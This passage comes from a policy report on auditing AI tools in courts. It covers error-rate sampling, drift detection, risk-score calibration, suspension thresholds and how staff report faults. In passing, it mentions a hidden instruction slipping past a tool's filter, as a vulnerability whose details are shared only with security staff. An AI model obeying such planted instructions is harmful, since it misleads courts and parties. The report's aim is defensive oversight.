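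The estimated error rate is 2%, or about 400 faulty summaries a year. Another sample of 400 might have contained 5 errors or 12, so the estimate needs a margin of error. The usual formula is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the estimated rate and n is the number of checks. Here it gives 1.4 percentage points, for an approximate 95% interval of 0.6% to 3.4%, so the tool may produce from 120 to 680 faulty summaries a year. With so few errors, an exact calculation is more reliable, and it gives an interval of about 0.9% to 3.9%.

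If the experts find no errors, the court still cannot conclude that the error rate is zero. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible rate is three divided by the number of checks. After 300 checks with no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 200 faulty summaries a year.

The sample has to be random because complaints and judges' own reports leave out the errors that nobody noticed. The experts should not check summaries they used themselves. Two of them should independently check some of the same summaries, because they may disagree about what is material. If they disagree on 5% of the summaries, an estimated error rate of 2% is not very meaningful.

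At 15 minutes per summary, 400 checks take 100 hours.

### Small courts and rare case types

The precision of an estimate depends on the number of checks and hardly at all on caseload size. A court with 200,000 summaries would get almost the same interval from 400 checks, and a court with 1,000 summaries would need nearly as many checks to match that precision.

Rare case types cause a similar problem within large courts. If 400 of the 20,000 summaries concern guardianship, a random sample of 400 would contain only about eight of them. The court can draw two samples instead, such as 100 guardianship summaries and 300 others. If experts find 10 errors in the guardianship sample (10%) and 3 in the other (1%), the court has found a serious problem that a single sample would probably have missed. To get the overall rate, the court must weight each result by the total number of summaries of that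 type, which gives about 1.2%. Adding the samples together would give 13 errors in 400, or 3.3%.

Comparing error rates between groups takes far more work. Suppose the tool makes material errors in 2% of summaries for people with a lawyer and 4% for people without one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference, experts need to check roughly 1,140 summaries per group, or 2,280 in total, which takes 570 hours. If the court split its 400 checks evenly, it would expect 4 errors in one group and 8 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

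A court with 60 guardianship cases a year would need 19 years to collect 1,140 of them, and the tool would have changed many times by then. Checking all 60 is still worthwhile because it may find errors in real cases. But if the court finds none, the tool's underlying error rate for such cases could still be about 5%.

Small courts therefore have two realistic options. They can look only for large differences, since distinguishing error rates of 2% and 10% takes about 135 checks per group, or they can pool their results. Twenty courts that use the same version of a tool could reach 1,140 checks per group if each did 57. Pooling can hide a fault that exists in only one court, so each court should still read its own errors. A small court that reports "no significant difference" between groups should also publish the confidence interval, because its sample may have been too small to detect a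 serious disparity.

### Retesting after each update

The court should keep a fixed set of test cases, with answers that experts have agreed on, and run every updated version of the tool on them before it goes live. It should do the same when its own staff edit the tool's instructions.

Running both versions on the same cases makes the comparison much more sensitive. Suppose the old version makes errors in 10 of 500 test cases and the new version in 14. If both versions fail on the same eight cases, the update has fixed two cases and broken six. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven more than a quarter of the time, so the totals alone don't justify rejecting the update. But the experts can also read the six new errors. If all six cite the same repealed statute, the court has found a fault, even though the difference in totals could easily be due to chance.

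The court should run each test case several times, because a language model's answers to the same case vary. It should keep the cases secret from the provider, who could otherwise tune the product to pass them. The court should also replace some of the cases every year, and a change in the law can make an agreed answer wrong.

Court Services Victoria is developing a lab that could host such tests. It will be separate from the main network and use only test data, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission. The Commission also cites a warning in Australia's national AI assurance framework that highly controlled tests may not reflect a tool's full risks. Fixed test cases should therefore supplement the random sample of real cases.

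### Detecting drift

Using both methods can help identify the cause of drift. If the tool does worse on the fixed cases, the software has probably changed. If it does as well as before on the fixed cases but worse on real ones, the cases or the law have probably changed.

The cases a system handles can change gradually. Bernalillo County in New Mexico, like Dane County, uses the PSA, a risk score that treats youth as a risk factor. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) reports that the median age in the county's jail rose from 32 in 2017 to 34 in 2023. Fewer defendants now fall into the young age bands, so the link between those bands and reoffending has become less certain.

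A court that checks small samples will be slow to detect drift. Suppose it spreads its 400 checks over the year, 100 per quarter, and the error rate doubles from 2% to 4%. The expected number of errors in each quarter's sample rises from two to four. If the court investigates whenever it finds four or more, it has a 57% chance of noticing the doubling in any one quarter. It will also have a false alarm in about 14% of quarters when the rate hasn't changed.

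Some measures take less work than reviewing samples, so software can track them every week between reviews: how many citations match no entry in the legal database, how many drafts judges discard and how long the drafts are. A sudden jump is a good reason to check more outputs that week instead of waiting for the next quarter, though it does not prove that the tool has become worse.

### Why override rates mislead

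The log makes it easy to calculate how often judges override a tool, but this rate doesn't show how many errors they miss. Suppose judges in two courts each receive 1,000 drafts and reject 50, an override rate of 5%. In one court, the tool made 50 serious errors and the judges caught all of them. In the other, it made 250 and the judges caught 50.

Severson and Ferguson found that judges in Bernalillo County followed the release conditions recommended under the PSA in 79.2% of cases, were stricter in 12.0%, and were more lenient in 8.8%. The judges therefore do not accept every recommendation, but the figures do not measure whether they depart from them in the right cases.

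A high override rate is also ambiguous, because judges may be rejecting good drafts. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining correction rates with qualitative reviews of cases and checking how much time reviewers spend. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests detecting rubber-stamping by auditing a sample of the cases in which the reviewer agreed with the system, and by requiring a documented reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. The audit is better for courts, because busy judges who must justify every agreement will probably paste in a standard sentence.

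For such an audit, experts could check 100 accepted drafts and 100 rejected ones without knowing which are which. If they find errors in 2 of the accepted drafts and 85 of the rejected ones, the judges are reviewing well. If the two figures are similar, the judges' decisions to accept or reject have little to do with the quality of the drafts.

*READY or Not* (2026), a framework for deploying AI agents, recommends measuring the reviewer's success rate, or at least stating it as an assumption. It cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

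### Planting errors in training files

A random sample contains too few errors to show how well reviewers catch them. If judges corrected 5 of the 8 errors in a sample of 400, the estimated catch rate is 63%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 91%.

Planted errors provide more data. Staff insert known mistakes into training files, and judges and clerks review these files as they would real ones. The mistakes should include omissions, such as a missing defence argument. If reviewers find 70 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate is about 61% to 79%. The court can also see which kinds of error they miss.

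The planted errors should be used only in training, never in real case files, because a missed one could harm a party. But people who know they are in training are likely to check more carefully than usual, so the test probably overstates their everyday catch rate. Invented errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, a problem the court can reduce by reusing real errors from earlier samples. The court should report results only for groups, or judges will treat the exercise as an exam and may refuse to take part.

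### Transcripts and accents

For some tasks, an expert can check whether the system's output is correct. They can compare a transcript with the recording, compare a citation with the judgment it refers to, or look for the witness's name in an anonymised text. Software can confirm that a cited case exists, but a person has to check whether it supports the argument.

The standard measure for transcripts is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. It gives every word equal weight. Harrington and colleagues give the example of a speaker who says "I was at home". Transcripts that read "I was home" and "I was not at home" both have an error rate of 25%. A court should therefore count material errors separately.

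Harrington and colleagues tested CrisperWhisper, a variant of OpenAI's speech recognition system Whisper, on 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester with non-standard English accents. Each recording had one speaker, lasted about five minutes and was made with a good microphone in a quiet room, so conditions were better than in many courtrooms. The system made 1,341 errors, affecting around 10% of the content. The best systems on a popular public leaderboard have an average error rate of about 4.4%, though the leaderboard uses different recordings and counts errors slightly differently.

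Wrong words made up 59% of the errors, missing words 37% and added words 4%. In 26.5% of these substitutions, the wrong words made sense, sounded like what the speaker had said and changed the meaning. There were roughly 210 such errors in a little over an hour of speech, or about three a minute. In one, "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that". The system also left out an eleven-second passage of about 50 words and supplied text for 57 of 69 passages that the researchers could not understand.

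A clerk who reads the transcript while listening to the recording may miss such errors, because reading the words influences what the clerk hears. Harrington and colleagues missed several errors in their own first rounds of correction, despite their training in phonetics. In a pilot study they cite, fewer than half of the participants corrected wrong place names and pronouns. For the random sample, a court should therefore have someone transcribe the recording without seeing the AI's transcript, then compare the two transcripts.

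The study had no speakers with a standard accent, so it cannot show how much the accents contributed. Other tests suggest that accent and dialect can greatly affect error rates. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a comparison of dictation systems, reported error rates below 5% on several sets of European recordings but between 48.8% and 61.8% on Emirati Arabic. Part of that gap may be artificial, because Arabic dialects have no standard spelling and a correct transcript can differ from the reference text.

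Error rates also vary by product. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) tested seven transcription systems on four videos of people with non-standard American accents. Average error rates ranged from 17% for Adobe to 31% for Google Meet. But Whisper's error rate ranged from 12% to 30% depending on the video, so four videos are too few to rank the products reliably.

This variation also affects how a court should draw its sample. The system will tend to repeat the same mistakes throughout one witness's testimony, so a thousand words from that witness are not a thousand independent checks. To compare accents, the court needs many speakers from each group but only a few minutes from each speaker.

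### Tasks without a correct answer

Two careful judges can give different sentences for the same crime without either being wrong, so experts cannot check a proposed sentence against a single correct answer, as they can with a transcript. If it is compared with past sentences instead, a tool that copied an old bias would score well. Appeals come too late and too rarely to be a good measure.

The court can still measure parts of the task. Experts can check whether the draft states the facts correctly, stays within the range the law allows and addresses each argument the parties raised.

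A court can also test the system for consistency. Staff write 200 invented case files and run each one through the system twice, changing only a detail that should not matter, such as a name that suggests a particular ethnicity. If the average proposed sentence rises from 10 months to 12, the court has found a bias without needing to know the right sentence. The test is cheap, uses no real case files and works for small courts because staff can write as many files as they need, but it detects only the biases that staff think to test for.

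### Calibration and unequal errors in risk scores

A risk score falls between these two kinds of task, because the court can check it only later, and only for some people. The basic requirement is calibration, which means, for example, that about 20 of every 100 people with a predicted risk of 20% go on to reoffend. To check calibration for different groups, the court sorts people into bands by score and compares the groups' observed reoffending rates within each band. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) used ten bands and found significant differences between Black and white people in three types of model.

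A tool can treat two groups alike in this respect and still make more false alarms in one of them. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and 200 people in group A and 100 in group B will reoffend. In both groups, the tool flags half of those who will reoffend, and half of its flags are correct:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 200 | 100 |
| People flagged as high-risk | 200 | 100 |
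| Correct flags | 100 | 50 |
| False alarms | 100 | 50 |
| False alarms among people who will not reoffend | 100 of 800 (12.5%) | 50 of 900 (5.6%) |

A person in group A who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get a high-risk label as a similar person in group B. When groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool can be equally reliable in its flags for both groups and also have equal false positive and false negative rates. The court has to decide whether it considers the difference in reliability or the difference in error rates more harmful, and should publish both.

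Real differences can be larger. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) reports COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants with no later violent offence on record, the tool flagged 14.2% of Black defendants and 4.9% of white defendants as high-risk for violence. These data count arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol. Heavier policing also gives people longer records, so it can raise the scores of people who would not have reoffended.

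California law requires regular validation of pretrial risk tools. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) notes that the statute also requires publishing the weight given to each factor and the risk levels by postal code. The breakdown by postal code can help reveal indirect bias like that suspected in OxRec's neighbourhood score.

### New Mexico's validation of the PSA

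Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, compared PSA scores with outcomes in 10,872 felony cases from two of New Mexico's judicial districts. Defendants with higher scores did worse on every measure:

| Outcome | Lowest risk | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|
| Appeared in court | 90.0% | 48.5% |
| No new arrest or charge | 92.0% | 59.6% |
| No new violent offence | 95.3% (no violence flag) | 87.3% (violence flag) |

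Validation studies usually summarise such results with the AUC, a measure of how well a tool ranks people. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The PSA scored 0.713 for missed court dates, 0.678 for new crime and 0.584 for violent crime. Severson and colleagues recommend that courts keep using the PSA, but tell judges more about its uncertainty and revalidate it every two years.

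The violence flag deserves more scepticism, because only 12.7% of the flagged defendants committed a new violent offence. Pollanen shows why this is hard to avoid when violence is rare. If 30 of 1,000 defendants would commit a violent offence, a tool as accurate as COMPAS was in Broward County would flag 12 of them, but also 89 of the other 970. Only 12% of its 101 flags would be correct. The AUC does not reveal this, because it stays the same however rare the outcome is. Recalibrating the score doesn't help either, since the same people remain at the top of the ranking.

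Pollanen proposes that courts not use a "high risk for violence" flag to support confident detention decisions if fewer than 20% of those flags are correct. New Mexico's flag would fail this test. The 20% limit is a value judgement, not a mathematical result, but a court that rejects it should say what share of wrong flags it would accept.

The validation could not compare racial groups, because race and ethnicity data were missing for 64.6% of defendants. In the earlier Bernalillo County study, the violence flag had an AUC of 0.530 for Black defendants, barely better than chance, and 0.585 for white defendants. The 99% intervals overlapped, so Severson and Ferguson found no significant difference. But even in this large dataset, only about 108 of the 1,690 Black defendants had committed a new violent offence, which is too few to conclude that the flag works equally well across racial groups.

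Poor records were a problem throughout New Mexico. Severson and colleagues started with 53,268 cases and had to drop almost 80% of them, largely because jail data from the other districts were unreliable. Some jails supplied handwritten or badly scanned release logs. A court that wants to validate a risk score in two years needs to start collecting usable data now.

### People who were detained

As with cash bail in Dane County, nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. Suppose a tool flags 100 people, judges detain 60 of them, and 6 of the 40 who go free reoffend. The observed reoffending rate is 15%, but the true rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the 60 would have reoffended, to 66%, if all of them would have.

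Validation studies usually leave out defendants who stay in custody throughout the pretrial period. Severson and colleagues say they excluded these defendants, but one of their tables lists only 83.4% of the final sample as released before trial. If the rest were in custody, they had little opportunity to reoffend or miss court, which would distort the results.

The missing outcomes are also the best objection to Pollanen's argument. Judges tend to detain the people they consider most dangerous, so violence may be more common than the data suggest, in which case more of the flags are correct. Pollanen replies that even if the true rate were 6% instead of 3%, a tool would have to flag people who will be violent about 16 times as readily as those who will not for half of its flags to be correct. Current tools flag them only about two to six times as readily. Pollanen also cites a study that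 used the chance assignment of cases to strict or lenient judges and found that releasing borderline defendants raised violent crime by only about 0.5 percentage points.

A court can use the same comparison if it assigns cases at random. At a minimum, it should publish how many flagged people it detained, together with the best-case and worst-case rates.

### When to investigate and when to suspend

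The court should set its thresholds before the tool goes live, because once people depend on a tool, they will find reasons to tolerate a bad result. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2026) says processing likely to pose a high risk to people's rights needs more formal and fail-safe oversight. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the Supervisor's checklist also covers whether operators have the authority to override or suspend a system.

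For the summarising tool, the thresholds could look like this:

| Finding | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| One serious error that reached a decision | Find the cause and check similar cases | Monitoring staff |
| Four or more errors in a quarterly sample of 100 | Check a larger sample | Monitoring staff |
| An update causes a new legal error in a test case | Hold back the update | Technical staff, with a judge |
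| The error rates of two groups differ by more than the agreed margin | Stop using the tool for the affected cases until experts have checked more of them | Named senior official |
| The error rate exceeds the agreed limit, or the same serious error keeps recurring | Suspend the tool | Named senior official |

The numbers are illustrative, and a tool that drafts judgments needs stricter ones.

The court also needs a rule for results that are too uncertain to show whether a tool's error rate is above the agreed limit. If the limit is 3%, the sample with 8 errors in 400 is one of these, because its interval runs from 0.6% to 3.4%. The tool would keep running if the court suspends tools only when the whole interval is above the limit, but it would have to stop if the court requires the whole interval to be below the limit. The second rule is better for tools whose errors a judge cannot easily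 see, such as risk scores, because the court must then prove that the tool is good enough. For a summarising tool, the court could check more cases before deciding. If the error rate stayed at 2%, about 750 checks in total would bring the upper end of the interval down to 3%.

Some faults can be established without statistics. If someone shows that the software uses the wrong formula, as happened with OxRec, the official should suspend the tool the same day.

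Reinstatement should be slower than suspension. The repaired tool should first pass the fixed test cases and then a fresh sample of real case files, with its output kept out of the proceedings. The committee that decides on reinstatement should include judges, and only that committee should be able to change the limits. It should not raise a limit for a tool that has just exceeded it.

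## How can judges and court staff report a fault or bias?

In many courts, staff know whom to tell when confidential data leak into an AI tool, but not whom to tell when the tool gives a wrong or biased answer. Kerala, a state in southern India, is an exception because its 2025 policy calls for reports of any error in an approved tool's output. Courts need such reports because a check of randomly sampled outputs can easily miss a rare fault that a clerk notices the day it happens.

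### What existing policies require

The table below compares Kerala's policy for its district courts, reproduced in Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI*, with the DC Courts' *AI Internal Use Policy* for the local courts of Washington, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) for England and Wales, and the New York State Unified Court System's *Interim Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It also includes the interim guidance that the US federal judiciary circulated in July 2025, as the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) described it in a letter to the Senate.

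| Courts | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerala | Judges and staff, including interns | Errors or other issues in an approved tool's output | Principal District Court, which forwards the report to the High Court's IT department | Promptly, then without delay |
| Washington, DC | Judges, staff, contractors and volunteers | Suspected issues with an AI tool, under the heading "Data security" | Manager; also IT security for breaches and the General Counsel's Office for leaks | Immediately |
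| England and Wales | Judges and their support staff | Unintended disclosure of confidential information, and possible security breaches | Leadership judge and Judicial Office | No deadline |
| New York | No reporting duty | Users correct errors and bias themselves | Questions about judges' ethics go to an advisory committee | No deadline |
| US federal courts | No duty mentioned | Users verify all output | No channel mentioned | No deadline mentioned |

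None of these texts provides for telling the parties or the public about a report.

Kerala's wording is the broadest, since "errors or other issues" covers both bias and omissions. But the reports go to an IT department, which may not recognise a missing legal argument as a fault. The duty to report also covers only approved tools. To report a dangerous error in ChatGPT, a clerk would have to admit using a tool that the policy tells staff to avoid.

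The DC policy could also cover biased output, because it refers to any "issue" and gives security breaches only as an example. But its instructions for the steps after telling the manager deal only with passwords, breaches and leaks. It also exempts tools that the courts have bought or developed, and faults in those tools could affect the most cases.

In England and Wales, judges must check the accuracy of AI output and bear in mind that it may be biased. The guidance of 8 October 2025 does not ask them to report the faults or bias they find, so a judge may correct a biased summary without telling anyone, and the next judge may get the same kind of summary. New York and California do not ask for reports either. California's Rule 10.430 requires users to take reasonable steps to remove biased content from material they use, according to *Administration of the Judicial Branch*.

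A federal judge told Law360 that the American federal guidance consists of general suggestions and that each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own AI policy (*As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags*, 2026). In October 2025 the judiciary's AI task force was considering an internal website where courts could share policies and good uses of AI. Such a site could also carry warnings about faults, though the letter describing it does not propose this.

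The most complete reporting rules are in the Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026), which went out for public comment in June and were still a draft when the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) reported on AI in Indian courts. The officer supervising a tool would have to immediately report any malfunction, error or bias with potential legal consequences to the court's AI secretariat. The secretariat would start repairs, record the incident in a database and share the lessons with the other High Courts. Each High Court would include its AI incidents in a published annual report, and training would cover how to report them.

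The draft makes the supervising officer responsible for reporting faults but gives the clerk who uses the tool every day no direct way to report them. It also does not require anyone to reply to the person who noticed the fault.

### Why insiders stay silent

Embarrassment can discourage judges from reporting a fault, because a useful report often includes the prompt. Judges in Victoria worry about their privacy and reputation if their AI searches and prompts become known, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*.

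Staff may also fear discipline. Under the Gujarat High Court's policy, reproduced by TaxGuru, whoever signs AI output is solely responsible for its errors, and any violation counts as misconduct. The policy requires users to verify AI output but has no procedure for reporting errors. A clerk who reported an error in the previous day's summary would therefore be admitting to misconduct. Violations can also lead to disciplinary action in Kerala, according to Universidad de los Andes' *Policy Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in District Judiciary*.

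A judge has another reason not to report a fault, because a report that a tool misled the court gives the losing party an argument on appeal. A law clerk who depends on the judge for a reference may not want to create that problem for the judge.

It is also hard to tell whether one odd output matters. Courts have published little about this, but there is better evidence from hospitals. In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US health department compared harm to patients in the public Medicare programme with the hospitals' own incident reports. Staff had not reported 86% of the harmful events. In most of these cases, they probably had not considered the event reportable.

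If court staff reported faults at the same rate, 14 reports would mean that about 100 faults had occurred. The real rate in courts could be higher or lower, but a court should not take a small number of reports as proof that its tool works well.

People also stop reporting if nothing seems to happen. Evans and colleagues surveyed 773 doctors and nurses in Australian hospitals for *Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting* (2006). The most common barrier to reporting was a lack of feedback, which 58% of the doctors and 62% of the nurses named.

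### What courts can learn from aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The United States then created the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has run it since 1976, because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licences. NASA's analysts read each report, call the reporter if they need more detail, and then remove the names. They alert whoever can fix the hazard and publish many of the anonymised reports.

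The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. Pilots who break a rule unintentionally can usually avoid a penalty if they report it within ten days. This gives them a reason to report it before anyone else finds out. The system has received more than two million reports, though NASA warns that voluntary reports cannot show how common a problem is.

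Courts could copy aviation's independent recipient for reports, its protection for honest mistakes and its warnings to others, but anonymity would be harder to copy. An aviation analyst can delete the flight number once the facts are clear because the flight is over, whereas a court needs the case number to correct the case. In a small court, the details may also identify the clerk even without a name.

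Pilots also share the danger with their passengers and usually notice a near miss. A judge or clerk is not harmed by a faulty AI summary and may never see what it left out. So even a well-designed reporting system will probably catch a smaller share of faults in courts than in aviation.

### A proposal for handling one report

The procedure below is a proposal, not a description of an existing system, and its figures are illustrative.

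On Monday, a clerk in a criminal court compares an AI summary with the 600-page case file. The summary covers every prosecution witness but omits a neighbour's statement on page 540 that supports the defendant's alibi. The judge read the summary on Friday and plans to give the verdict on Thursday.

The clerk takes the statement to the judge at once, then opens a form with a button next to the summary. Filling it in should take about five minutes, since the software can copy much of the information from the log:

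| Field | Entry | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Case, task and time | Summary of a criminal file, Friday 09:40 | Software |
| Versions of the tool, model and fixed instructions | Copied from the log | Software |
| Type of fault | Omission | Clerk |
| What is wrong | Alibi statement on page 540 is missing | Clerk |
| Who has relied on the output | Judge has read it; no ruling yet | Clerk |
| Next decision, and whether anyone is in custody | Verdict on Thursday; defendant in custody | Clerk |
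| Seen before? | Not sure | Clerk |
| Who may know the reporter's name | Only the person handling the report | Clerk |

The form must accept "not sure" as an answer, and it should not ask for the cause of the fault, which a clerk usually cannot know. The other types of fault on the list should include invented content, bias, data leaks and suspected manipulation, so that staff do not need a separate channel for each.

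The Philippine Supreme Court's 2026 framework requires some of the same information when people disclose that they used AI. They must state the tool's version and purpose and confirm that the output remains available for review, Olegario writes in *Supreme Court Sets Governance Framework for Responsible Use of Human-Centered Augmented Intelligence*.

Sending the form automatically stops the relevant log entries from being deleted and saves the original summary, the input files and the fixed instructions in the sealed part of the log. This should happen before anyone asks the tool for a new summary, which might overwrite the old one.

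Technical staff then run the same file through a copy of the tool ten times. If the statement is missing every time, they have a fault they can study. The fault may still be real if the statement appears every time, because a tool that omits it in one run out of five has about an 11% chance of including it in all ten.

**Sorting by severity.** A trained member of the monitoring staff reads each report on the day it arrives, with a judge from another chamber on call for legal questions. There are three levels:

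- **Urgent:** the fault could affect someone's liberty or safety, or a decision due within a week. The official who can suspend the tool hears about it the same day.
- **Serious:** the fault could affect the outcome of a case, but no decision is imminent. Staff investigate within three working days.
- **Minor:** the fault is unlikely to affect any outcome. Staff review these reports together every month, because ten small faults of the same kind may point to a larger one.

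A reader who is unsure puts the report in the higher level. The clerk's report is urgent because the defendant is in custody and the verdict is three days away.

Staff next look for the same fault elsewhere. They check 50 summaries of other long files and find that six omit a defence document. All the missing documents come after page 500, where the tool stops reading. The limit applies to both sides, but in this court the defence usually files later than the prosecution, so its evidence is more likely to be left out. The official therefore bars the use of the tool on files of more than 500 pages until the provider repairs it.

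The first warning to other courts should go out by Tuesday, even if the cause is still unclear. It should include the tool's name and version, a description of the fault without case details, and instructions for checking for it, such as "Compare the end of each long file with its summary." A second message should follow once the cause is known. If the fault is a vulnerability, such as a hidden instruction that gets past the tool's filter, only the other courts' security staff should receive the details until it is repaired, because people would otherwise learn from the warning how to exploit it.

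The court notifies the provider and sends it an invented 600-page file that reproduces the fault, so no real evidence leaves the court. It asks which other customers use the same version and when a repair will be ready. It also tells the provider not to change the tool until the court has saved a copy of the faulty version. If the fault may be a serious incident under the AI Act, the legal deadlines also apply.

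The clerk who reported the fault gets a confirmation and a reference number on Monday, and the first findings by Friday. A final message explains what the court changed or why it changed nothing. It might say, "The tool stopped reading at page 500. We have restricted its use and are checking 340 earlier cases." A short monthly list of reports and results, without names, would show other staff that reporting has an effect.

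The form should also let a clerk send a report directly to the special supervisor within the judiciary. This matters most if the judge has told the clerk to ignore the fault.

### When must the court tell the parties?

The defendant's lawyer does not yet know that the judge read a one-sided summary, and the policies in Kerala, Washington, New York, and England and Wales do not address whether the court must disclose this. Many policies do not require judges to disclose that they used AI at all. Colombia requires it, but New Zealand's guidelines say judges need not disclose their use of a generative chatbot, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission. India's draft would require courts to tell the parties when AI materially assists with certain tasks, but it does not expressly cover faults discovered later.

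There is a good argument against disclosure. Judges have always relied on clerks' notes, and a judge who finds a mistake in one rereads the file without telling anyone. The judge in this case can do the same before Thursday. A notice for every faulty draft could also overwhelm the parties, prompt tactical motions and reveal how the judge prepares a decision.

But the judge knows only about the omission that the clerk found. The defence knows its own evidence best and can quickly say whether anything else is missing. The judge may also have formed a view of the case on Friday that reading the missing statement does not fully undo. And if the defendant is convicted and appeals in a place that, like Chubut, requires proof of concrete harm, the defence will lack the evidence it needs if it was never told about the omission.

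A workable rule would be to tell all parties when a materially wrong output has reached the person deciding the case and the parties can still act on the information. Its effect would depend on the stage of the case:

- If the clerk catches the omission before the judge reads the summary, the court corrects it and counts it in its statistics, but need not notify the parties.
- If the judge has read the summary but not yet decided, the court informs both sides in time for them to comment.
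- If the judge has already decided and an appeal is possible, the court informs both sides immediately and, where the law allows, extends the deadline for an appeal.
- If the judgment is final, the court informs the people affected when they may have a ground for reopening the case or are still in prison or under supervision.

This might not produce many notices. Suppose a tool writes 20,000 summaries a year, 400 contain a material error, and clerks catch 70% of these before a judge reads them. Even if the court later discovered every remaining error, it would have to notify the parties in only 120 cases, or 0.6% of the total.

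The notice can be short: "An AI summary of the file omitted the statement on page 540. The judge read the summary on Friday and has since read the statement." It does not need to include the judge's prompts or the clerk's name. The court should send it even if the judge thinks the omission made no difference, because it is hard for the judge to assess that alone. If the judge refuses, the special supervisor should be able to send it.

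Disclosure may still discourage reporting, since a clerk can foresee that a report will lead to an awkward notice. Medicine deals with this by keeping reports confidential but not the underlying facts. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects the confidentiality of analyses that hospitals prepare for specialised safety organisations, but not the patient's original medical record. In England, a statutory duty of candour requires health providers to tell patients about certain harmful incidents. A court could likewise keep the clerk's report and the internal discussion confidential while disclosing the faulty summary and the correction.

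### Protection from retaliation

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work and have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true. An employer may not dismiss, demote or otherwise punish them for a report that follows the directive's rules. If a whistleblower suffers a disadvantage after reporting, the employer must prove that it acted for another reason.

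The directive also requires the recipient of an internal report to acknowledge it within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. These deadlines are far too long to help before Thursday's verdict, but they give the clerk a legal right to an answer. The clerk may also report directly to the competent outside authority. The directive sets stricter conditions for protecting people who go to the press, for example that the authorities have failed to act in time or that the public is in imminent danger.

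Article 87 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers only infringements of the Act, which leaves important gaps for court staff. A tool that omits an alibi statement does not necessarily infringe the Act. A court would probably infringe it by knowing about such a fault in a high-risk system and neither suspending the tool nor informing the provider, but those duties do not start until December 2027. Even then, Article 87 would not cover most faults in ordinary transcription tools, although national law may protect the people who report them.

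The directive also does not affect national rules on the secrecy of judicial deliberations. A clerk can probably report that the summariser drops late documents without breaching those rules, but may breach them by attaching the judge's draft verdict to show that the judge relied on the summary. The form should therefore cover the tool and its output, and leave it to the special supervisor to request anything from the deliberations.

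Protection elsewhere depends on who is reporting. The US Whistleblower Protection Act covers employees of the executive branch, so federal law clerks rely mainly on the judiciary's own employment rules. In the United Kingdom, judges' protection was uncertain until *Gilham v Ministry of Justice* (2019). Claire Gilham, a district judge, had complained about the effects of cost cuts, including a lack of secure courtrooms. The lower courts held that she was not a "worker" and could not claim whistleblower protection. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that excluding judges would violate their human rights.

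Courts can close these gaps without waiting for legislators. A court's AI policy could promise not to discipline anyone who reports an honest mistake within ten days of discovering it, as in aviation. The promise should cover mistakes in checking an output and the use of an unapproved tool, but not deliberate concealment. In Gujarat, a clerk who found Monday's error on Tuesday would then be able to report it without risking a misconduct case.

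## How can parties, lawyers and researchers report a fault or bias?

A party can appeal against a judgment. An appeal may correct the judgment, but it seldom leads anyone to examine the AI system behind it. In some places, a party can also complain about the system itself, and this may lead to a repair without changing the judgment. Both routes depend on knowing that the court used AI, and outsiders often do not know this.

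### Finding out that a court used AI

AI became an issue in the Esquel robbery case only because a judge forgot to delete a line written by a chatbot. Parties should not have to rely on such mistakes. Under Article 33 of the National Council of Justice's resolution, Brazilian courts must explain in simple language how they use AI in their services, for example through system notices and guides. But each judge decides whether to mention AI in a judgment. A Brazilian litigant may know that the court has a drafting tool without knowing whether it drafted the judgment in their case.

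A register has the same limit, because it lists systems and not cases, but it can still give lawyers a useful warning. Brazil's public list must show when a court has suspended or discontinued a system. A lawyer who sees in May that a court has suspended its summarising tool therefore has a reason to reread clients' judgments from April. However, the council may remove such systems from the list if it publicly explains why. It should keep the old entries, because a lawyer who looks a year later might otherwise find nothing.

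The simplest remedy is a line in each judgment that names the tool, its version and its task. The court can copy this information from its log.

### Loomis and the secret formula

Even a party who knows about the system may be unable to test it. A Wisconsin judge referred to Eric Loomis's high-risk score from COMPAS when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not check the score's accuracy because the company behind COMPAS treated its formula as a trade secret.

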